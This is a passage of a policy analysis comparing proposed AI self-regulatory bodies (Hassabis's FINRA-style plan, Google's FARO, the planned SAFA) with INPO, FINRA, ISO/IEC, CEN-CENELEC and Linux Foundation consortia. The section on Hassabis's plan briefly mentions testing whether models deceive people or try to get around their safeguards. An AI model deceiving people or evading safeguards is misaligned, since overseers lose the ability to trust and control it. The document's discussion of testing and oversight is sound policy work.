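AI looks easier to organise than either industry in terms of the number of companies involved. There are fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear utilities, and they already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum. Newcomers are more of a problem for AI. INPO recruited every utility just after they had all been through the same shock, and it is now struggling to recruit reactor start-ups that haven't. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026, according to Camacho. Another, Oklo, which Altman has backed, hoped to join, while Aalo Atomics thought it "too early" to commit fully. New companies enter AI more often than they enter nuclear power, and some of them publish their models' weights.

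AI labs share less of a common fate than nuclear operators did, because they compete directly. In the 1980s American households had to buy electricity from their local utility, so other utilities could not win its customers after an accident. An AI customer can change models in an afternoon. A catastrophe might still bring strict laws or a public backlash for every lab, but after a smaller accident the other labs could gain customers. A law like the Price-Anderson Act that made all frontier developers help pay for a disaster caused by any one of them would give them a reason to care about each other's safety before a catastrophe.

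Competition also makes peer inspection difficult, as the oil spill commission found when it considered an INPO for offshore drilling. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators, and they worried about revealing it to competitors and about breaking antitrust law. Some reactor start-ups now want non-disclosure agreements before they will talk to INPO. An OpenAI engineer on loan to inspect Anthropic would see training methods worth a great deal to OpenAI. A body for AI would therefore need permanent inspectors instead of engineers on loan, and it would have to pay them roughly what the labs do. The labs could afford this, but inspectors who never go back to a lab would gradually fall behind the research.

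Nuclear operators had another advantage in that safety made them money. A simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million to recover from, by Place's estimate, and a plant that avoids shutdowns sells more electricity. Some AI safety work pays in the same way, since customers want reliable models. But few customers will pay more for a model because it refuses to help with a pathogen, and the tests can delay a release. AI labs also have no mutual insurer to charge them more for a bad grade. The oil spill commission suggested that the government, which owns the offshore oil, could make membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling. The government might be able to attach a similar condition to federal AI contracts.

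Outsiders would also need figures that the labs don't control. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because both had to report their emissions in pounds by law. The danger of an AI model has no equivalent unit, and an industry body that graded its own members in secret would be even harder to evaluate than INPO.

Electric utilities provide good evidence that the regulator matters most. INPO and the NRC both oversaw their nuclear plants, but many of the same companies also stored toxic ash from burning coal. They opposed regulation of the ash and offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that also runs nuclear plants. Investment banks had a similar experience with a voluntary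 programme that left them to assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission called it "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it the same year.

An AI lab that received the equivalent of a 5 could keep selling its model, much as Philadelphia Electric kept running Peach Bottom, and CAISI could not step in as the NRC did.

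## FINRA and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that can put American stockbrokers out of business. Brokerage firms fund it and hold some of its board seats. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one that no government agency would supervise.

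### How FINRA polices brokers

Congress has let securities dealers regulate themselves under SEC supervision since 1938. Their association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Individual brokers must register too, and Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* reports that there were 639,723 of them in 2025.

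FINRA drafts its own rules, but most of them need the SEC's approval. Its examiners inspect members' records, and a firm that refuses to hand them over can lose its membership. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA funds this work with members' fees and no taxpayer money, according to its *Financial Reports and Policies*. It files fee increases with the SEC, as it did in November 2024. It also leaves fines out of its budget, so it does not rely on them to pay its staff (FINRA, 2026).

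In 2025 FINRA reported 431 disciplinary actions, 22% fewer than the year before, but the money it ordered firms and brokers to pay rose by 77% to $154 million. These figures come from an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, cited in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Only ten of the fines reached $1 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, and a large bank can easily afford that. Expulsion is a far more serious threat because a firm needs membership to deal with the public. FINRA expelled four firms in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*.

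FINRA's record is mixed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. FINRA could presumably have barred more of these offenders. But it does publish brokers' disciplinary histories, which made the study possible and which customers can check before they invest.

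### The NASDAQ price-fixing scandal

The standard warning about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, dates from when FINRA was still the NASD. In the early 1990s the NASD both owned the NASDAQ stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. The dealers made money from the spread, the gap between the price they paid for a share and the higher price they sold it for. They quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as narrow as 12.5 cents.

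The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 1991 trading in 100 heavily traded NASDAQ stocks. In 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as ⅛ or ⅜, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. At a 25-cent spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 at a 12.5-cent spread. Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, and dealers in several of the biggest stocks began using odd eighths almost at once. The sudden change is hard to explain unless the dealers had been following a shared convention.

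In 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had harassed competitors who offered narrower spreads, and that the NASD, under the dealers' influence, had failed to enforce its own rules. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million over five years on policing the market, and it separated its regulatory work from running NASDAQ. The dealers paid investors about $1 billion to settle a civil case.

The SEC had supervised the NASD throughout, so a backstop doesn't prevent capture. Two academics found the problem, using price quotes that outsiders could obtain. But the SEC could then demand evidence and make the NASD reform.

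### How much power a private regulator can have

A recent court case limits what even a supervised body can do. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Utah, through an expedited process that could have closed the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional, because a private body may help carry out federal law only if a government agency supervises it, and a review would come too late for a firm that had already closed. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the case, but it let the disciplinary proceedings continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

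An AI body with the power to keep models off the American market would probably face the same limit. A federal agency would have to be able to review a ban before it took effect, and the review could take longer than testing the model. If the lab could sell the model during the review, the ban might come too late to matter. But if sales were blocked until the review ended, the lab could lose most of the model's commercial life to a mistaken ban.

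### Hassabis's plan, step by step

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis asked the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee the body, and the industry would provide most of its funding because good researchers and large-scale testing are expensive. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that independent members would form a majority and that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

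The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, and models that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The rules could apply to such models from any country, whether open or closed, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body would encourage frontier labs to publish technical details, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research.

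Hassabis would update the thresholds regularly as AI improves. If the body raised them each time, the rules would no longer cover last year's frontier model, even though it would be as dangerous as before. This could matter soon, because Hassabis told Axios that open models might have today's hacking abilities, and much graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months.

Next, labs would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test the model's abilities in hacking, biology and other dangerous areas. It could also check whether the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Labs would help develop the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests, perhaps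 every quarter.

Hassabis wrote that the review period would be "up to 30 days", although Fortune (2026) describes it as "at least 30 days". His wording would allow a lab to submit a model the day before release. SecureBio needed most of its 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra to test for biological risks alone, so a minimum review period would be more useful than a maximum.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", labs could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. Hassabis thought this requirement could follow quickly, but he did not say who would judge the tests ready. The labs would have an interest in delaying that judgment. Congress would probably also have to pass a law to make the tests compulsory, as it did for brokers.

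The body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs "if deemed necessary". Hassabis did not specify what evidence would justify one, or whether a lab could refuse. He hoped that the American framework would become the starting point for shared international standards, but did not propose a mechanism for this, such as Altman's offer of access to models in return for compliance.

### Google's own version

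Google had already proposed a similar body in June. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls it the "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). An agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would oversee FARO and could veto its decisions. Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member.

Google would at first define a frontier model as one that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, which is 100 times the level at which the MIRI researchers would ban training. NIST or FARO would then replace this threshold with a test of whether the model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This test is better than ranking models against the latest ones, because a model that can help someone build a weapon stays covered when a more capable one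 comes out.

The audits are a weaker part of the proposal. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, such as system cards. The company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Google reasonably wants to protect trade secrets and keep attackers from learning about security flaws. But auditors who read only these documents are unlikely to discover what the company left out, and the public would not learn what the auditors found. Google expects audits of the models themselves to come later, once FARO has adopted technical standards.

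Google also wants other governments to accept FARO's approval automatically through reciprocity agreements. Those governments would have little reason to agree as long as FARO checked only whether labs followed their own procedures.

Google cites several American precedents besides FINRA, but they don't all support the same conclusion. One is the American Medical Association, but doctors can practise without joining it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes standards for the power grid, is a more useful example. Its standards were voluntary until Congress made them compulsory after a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people.

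### How the supervised version stalled

In July, Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan. The White House was already reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, and both Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its standards. Banks were worried about AI-assisted hacking, and the labs wanted something more predictable than that summer's sudden restrictions on their models.

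The SEC would have been an odd supervisor, since it has no experience testing AI models for biological risks. CAISI was a more natural choice, but its director, Chris Fall, resigned that month after only three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

The White House drafted an executive order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays the technology publication The Information's account of what happened next. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, and the order stalled. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

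Competition with China also worked against the plan. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models. The investor David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed the United States for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

### What the three companies are planning

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea had come from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). People familiar with the talks told The Information that the talks had started before 12 September, when Dario Amodei publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*).

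Most of the details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. No launch appears to have been announced by early December.

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. The last two jobs could be especially useful because labs have made many vague promises and anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor.

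The working group had discussed several possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not formally approached some of these people. Barnes and Christiano would bring technical knowledge, but Christiano would have to give up his OpenAI seat to count as independent.

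The group had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted SAFA to add its own tests. A second set of tests could catch dangers that CAISI misses. It could also let a lab choose which organisation tests it, unless the two shared their results and a lab had to pass both sets of tests.

Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to join the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to judge this, so its founders could end up deciding when their competitors need testing. SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out either (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

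### SAFA compared with FINRA

The companies describe FINRA as their model, but SAFA would lack most of the features that make FINRA hard to ignore.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan once compulsory | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | No membership rule, but every frontier model needs a pass | Undecided |
| Who oversees it | The SEC, which approves most rules | The federal government | No government agency |
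| How it checks | Examiners inspect members' records | Testers examine each model before release | Supports outside tests; may run its own |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion, which ends a firm's business with the public | Exclusion of the model from the US market | Unknown |
| Outside appeal | The SEC, then federal courts | Not specified | Unknown |

Suppose testers find that a new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and the lab disagrees. Under the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan, the lab could not release the model in the United States until it passed. Under SAFA, the lab could release the model anyway, and leave if the other members objected. If SAFA published the result, people harmed by the model could use the failed test against the lab, because American courts often treat an industry's own standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. But this would help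 only after the harm, and only if SAFA was willing to embarrass one of its founders.

Compulsory membership also affects the content of the rules. Brokers who dislike a new FINRA rule can complain to the SEC, but they can't leave without giving up their business. SAFA would have to keep its rules acceptable to all three founding labs, because the departure of any one would discredit it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an industry-funded AI evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. FINRA is also funded by its industry, but its members have to pay, and public governors outnumber industry governors on its board. A lab that disliked SAFA's findings, by contrast, could stop its contributions. A commitment to fund SAFA for ten years, with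 no right to withdraw, would remove much of this pressure, and the companies could make one without waiting for Congress.

Operating without government has some advantages. The companies can start sooner, and a change in White House policy would not close SAFA. SAFA would also avoid the constitutional problem in the Alpine case, because it would not exercise government power. But if it became too friendly to its members, no agency could force it to reform the way the SEC forced the NASD to.

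### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

SEC supervision also gives FINRA some protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix their members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. The NASDAQ dealers had no such protection for their spreads because the SEC had never approved those spreads. AI labs would also lack this protection if they made rules for one another through SAFA.

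The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge a technical standard by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, and a shared test for biological risks would probably be legal. An agreement to hold back products is legally much riskier, because courts often condemn agreements to limit output without considering whether they have any benefits. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed to delay their next models by three months, their customers would have to keep using older models, and none of the three would lose business to the others.

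Safety concerns may not be enough to justify limits on competition. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, holding that an association can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI labs could argue that they are postponing a danger without restricting price competition, but they would still be making a similar claim that competition leads to unsafe products.

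Companies can also use standards to exclude rivals. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel side immunity from an antitrust suit. An open-source developer could bring a similar case if SAFA wrote a standard that only closed models could meet, and could recover three times its losses if it won. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as asking "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting." Gomez has an interest in the answer because Cohere competes with those labs, but a judge in an antitrust case would ask much the same thing.

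To reduce the risk, the labs could ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it would challenge their plan, although this would not stop private lawsuits. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards organisations face if they notify the government and follow open, balanced procedures, but it does not protect the companies taking part. SAFA could also publish a danger threshold and leave each lab to decide independently whether to stop. That would be safer legally, but each lab would again have to worry that the others would not stop.

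Companies may lawfully lobby together for the government to impose a slowdown. The law therefore favours the supervised version of Hassabis's plan, at least for its most ambitious feature, a coordinated pause. Without a federal agency or an exemption from Congress, SAFA could standardise tests much more easily than it could coordinate a pause.

### The critics and the companies' reply

The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose writers include former AI advisers at the National Security Agency and NIST, supports the idea of a FINRA-style body but raises problems that did not arise with brokers. An organisation with early access to every lab's best models would be a prime target for spies, and its findings might be national secrets. Governments in Europe and Asia would hesitate to let an American body funded by American companies set international standards.

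The article recommends that labs pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested". This would be a good rule for SAFA too. The main difficulty is finding the outside money, but writing standards costs far less than running large tests, so a foundation or a few governments could plausibly afford it.

Other critics object to self-regulation more generally. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* argues that labs need to make decisions in the public interest. Google would give frontier risks a special regulator and leave most other harms to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts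 as Harm* objects that the company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

The companies reply that voluntary standards can lead to legislation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Hassabis's framework "excellent" and said that outside testing should produce standards "to feed into policy", according to Axios. OpenAI is pursuing voluntary standards while asking Congress for legislation. The White House has told the labs to agree among themselves first, so it would be unfair to blame them for doing so.

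Voluntary standards can become law, as they did for the power grid, although that took a huge blackout. A voluntary plan can also give a regulator a reason to wait, as happened with coal ash. SAFA would be more convincing as a first step if its founders committed in advance to supporting a law that made its tests compulsory, with a date and a named federal supervisor.

The labs are arranging audits before anyone has agreed what an audit should cover. In September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed an accord with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If SAFA opens in early 2027, it will have to decide whether to certify auditors its founders have already chosen.

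## Technical standards bodies, from ISO to the Appia Foundation

SAFA's founders plan to write AI standards among themselves, but older bodies with members from most of the world already write such standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) dates from 1906 and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) from 1947. Their standards are voluntary, and companies follow them because customers ask them to, products have to work together, or a law refers to the standards. In AI, ISO and IEC have agreed on vocabulary and on how a company should manage its work, but not on how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

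### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one per country. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, dates from 2017. Companies have no vote, but their employees do much of the drafting, as experts whom the national bodies nominate. According to ISO, these experts act independently and not as national delegates. Outside groups can apply to comment on drafts, and some can propose new standards, but they can't vote either.

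A single rulebook for ISO and IEC took effect on 5 October 2026, as Rossi (2026) announced in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. Under the rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote. In all but small committees, at least five of them must also promise experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the national bodies comment on it until the committee's chair decides that there is consensus, meaning general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair must try to resolve such opposition but can go ahead if that fails.

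The national bodies then vote, usually twice. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote. If 10 participating members vote against the draft and everyone else votes for it, it just passes both tests, but one more vote against would defeat it. No country can pass or block a standard alone, however large its AI industry.

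The standard voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, excluding drafting. An older ISO planning guide gives three years as the default for a whole project. Under the new rules, ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, unless it gets an extension of up to a year. A committee that began writing a biological test when GPT-6.2 Astra came out might finish it several model generations later.

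### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The best-known AI standard from this process is ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. A new management standard needs a separate justification before work can start, because companies already have to follow many such standards. SC 42 began work on 42001 around 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was new. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4 came out.

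The text contains very little about particular models, so it did not go out of date in the meantime. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, give people responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on the public, and keep checking and improving its work. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation explains which it has left out and why.

ISO leaves certification to private firms. A company hires a firm, preferably one that a national accreditation body has vetted. The auditors review the company's documents, then interview staff and look for evidence that they follow the documented procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

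Such a certificate is evidence that a lab has put someone in charge of AI risks and keeps records of them. This matters because a lab that doesn't record incidents is unlikely to learn from them. But it doesn't show that any model has passed a safety test. Two labs might find that their new models give some help with making a pathogen. If one cancelled its release, while the other documented the risk, had a senior manager accept it and released the model, both could keep their certificates. Chemical companies' audits under Responsible Care had much the same limitation.

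The European Union has rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of compliance with its AI Act. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act addresses harm to other people, which a company can cause while meeting all its objectives.

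### The Internet's engineers don't vote

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical rules that let computers exchange data, has no national delegations or formal members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue, and the finished standards are free to read. Participants speak as individuals, although many work for large technology companies that pay for their time.

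A working group's chair looks for "rough consensus", which means the group has to address every serious objection but can go ahead if someone remains unpersuaded. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support without counting votes. Counting would make little sense because anyone can attend, and a company could send fifty employees. The chair is supposed to judge the arguments instead, and people who disagree with the chair's decision can appeal.

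IETF engineers also care about "running code". If two teams independently write programs from the same specification and the programs can exchange data, the specification probably works. A safety threshold has no such test. A lab can run a model for months without learning whether the limit on the model's biological knowledge was too high, and the first clear evidence might be an attack.

### How voluntary standards gain legal force

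World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give international standards some legal weight. Governments must base their technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges found that the EU had broken this rule in a dispute with Peru. European law reserved the name "sardines" for one species, but Peru wanted to sell another under a name such as "Pacific sardines", which a voluntary international food standard allowed.

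A government that wrote its own AI testing rules could face a similar challenge if an ISO standard already covered the subject. It is less clear how far these rules reach, because they apply to products and many customers use AI models as an online service.

A standard that companies use worldwide may not count as an international standard under the WTO's principles, which include openness, transparency and impartiality. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges refused to treat a "dolphin-safe" tuna scheme as an international standard because new countries could join only by invitation. Standards from a body founded by three American labs would probably fail for a similar reason.

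The EU gives standards more direct legal force. Under the AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or policing, must meet broad requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards with the technical detail. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it receive a "presumption of conformity", which means the law treats them as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless shown otherwise. A company can comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements.

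The first of these harmonised standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it gained legal effect on 14 October. Companies that already have a management system based on ISO/IEC 42001 can build on that system, since BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes a mapping between it and the Act's obligations.

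CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". That is overstated, since the standard covers only one article of the Act. It also does little to restrain frontier developers as such, whose main duties under the Act come from separate rules on general-purpose models, with a Code of Practice to help them comply.

### How late standards delayed the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the standards by August 2025. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith says they missed the date because their committee, JTC 21, was unusually large and diverse and had little time and money, and because the EU wanted standards on subjects where no established practice existed. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

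In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would skip the vote if the enquiry went well, and leave any comments for the next edition. This would save time, but a company could gain a presumption of conformity from a text with flaws that reviewers had already pointed out.

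Lawmakers then delayed the high-risk rules. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before most of those rules would have applied. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, a delay of a year. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gives the late standards as one reason. National governments had also been slow to set up the authorities and checking procedures that the Act needs.

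Some companies with experts on JTC 21 will have benefited from the delay. There is no sign that they caused it, and Smith's reasons seem enough to explain it. He also points to similar delays in other industries, including a revision of a cement standard that has been going on for over a decade. But a law that relies on a private committee gives the companies on that committee little reason to hurry, unless the government can finish the work without them. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, although it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

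### Company consortia

Companies can also write specifications without going through national bodies. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) for this purpose in December 2025. Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a common protocol, but only 110 implementations with one, because each application and each tool needs to support it only once.

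OpenAI and Google both adopted MCP within months of its release in November 2024, although it came from a competitor. The AAIF also took over goose, an AI agent from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. The AAIF therefore began with software people were already using, whereas an ISO committee usually begins with a proposal.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) had 146 members by February 2026, including the Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Three months later it had 190, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists Consumer Reports and the U.S. Army among the newcomers. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs the governing board, which handles money and strategy, while the engineers who maintain each project keep control of its technical direction. This protects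 the protocol from members who want to buy changes, but most of the maintainers also work for technology companies.

The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched on 17 June 2026, will write criteria for checking whether AI models and applications meet existing standards and laws. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). They do not include Anthropic, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

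Appia's main idea is to let companies reuse evidence along the supply chain. Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, and a bank buys the tool. Today the bank might ask the firm how the model resists manipulation, and the firm might have to ask OpenAI or run its own tests. Under Appia's plan, OpenAI would show once that the model meets the relevant criteria. The firm would pass on that evidence and test only what it had added, such as how the tool ranks candidates.

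This could save a lot of repeated work, especially for small firms. But evidence about a model may not hold for the finished product. A firm can weaken a model's safeguards by training it further, or give it access to tools that turn a harmless mistake into a damaging one. The original developer may also update the model after the test. Appia's criteria will need to specify which changes invalidate earlier evidence, and companies selling AI products will want few changes on that list.

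Appia launched with a white paper but had not yet written its specifications. It presents them as a way to apply standards, but some may become standards themselves, according to *Google, Microsoft offer specs to help you prove your AI is behaving*. Two earlier Linux Foundation specifications, OpenChain and SPDX, became ISO/IEC standards in 2020 and 2021 through a well-used fast track for texts from outside organisations. National bodies would still vote on an Appia text, but companies would have written it, and if it were adopted, WTO rules could discourage governments from departing from it.

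Some of Appia's members would profit from criteria that require more assessment. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells compliance software, and Armilla AI works in AI insurance. These members know how assessments work in practice, and their interest in more assessment may partly offset the AI developers' interest in less. Neither group represents the people a bad hiring tool would reject. Appia wants to bring in academics and governments and set up an advisory board, but advisers would have less power than members with votes.

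### Who writes the text

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that companies' success in private international standard-setting depends on more than technical skill and market size. Companies did best when they heard about proposals early and their country presented a single position. European countries, where a single national body usually coordinates the work, therefore had an advantage at ISO and IEC over the United States, which has many competing standards organisations.

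American labs might reasonably prefer consortia for this reason. Governments have no vote in a consortium, and influence depends more on which companies pay to join, supply the engineers and control products that everyone else wants to connect to.

ISO and IEC have an important advantage because China takes part. Chinese labs are more likely to use a standard that Chinese experts helped write than one from SAFA. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair worked for Huawei, while the American national body ran the secretariat. Some American analysts worried about Chinese influence over the committee. China has one vote, so its delegates can't impose a standard that most other countries oppose, but they can influence the drafts by sending more experts and making more proposals, as any country can.

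It is hard to find out who sits on the European committee, JTC 21. Its online platform lists each expert's appointing national body but not their employer, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own sample, in which only 16% of people came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission, however, cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

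These figures may be compatible, because the Commission's total includes two more groups, and an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients. Either way, headcounts are a poor measure of who has time to write the drafts. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and a small-business association leads the group that produced EN 18286. But ANEC's EU operating grant has to cover its work on every kind of standard, and it averages €1.37 million a year, which a large AI company could spend on a few engineers.

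Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must have no conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude AI companies and the expertise the committee needs. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against disclosing them. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and main clients would be an easy first step.

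### Why formats are easier to agree on than safety thresholds

MCP spread quickly because a company that refuses to use a common format mostly hurts itself. Suppose two labs would each earn $10 million from a product if they used the same format, and $4 million if they used different ones. They may argue about which format to choose, but once they have chosen, neither gains by switching alone, so nobody needs to inspect or fine them.

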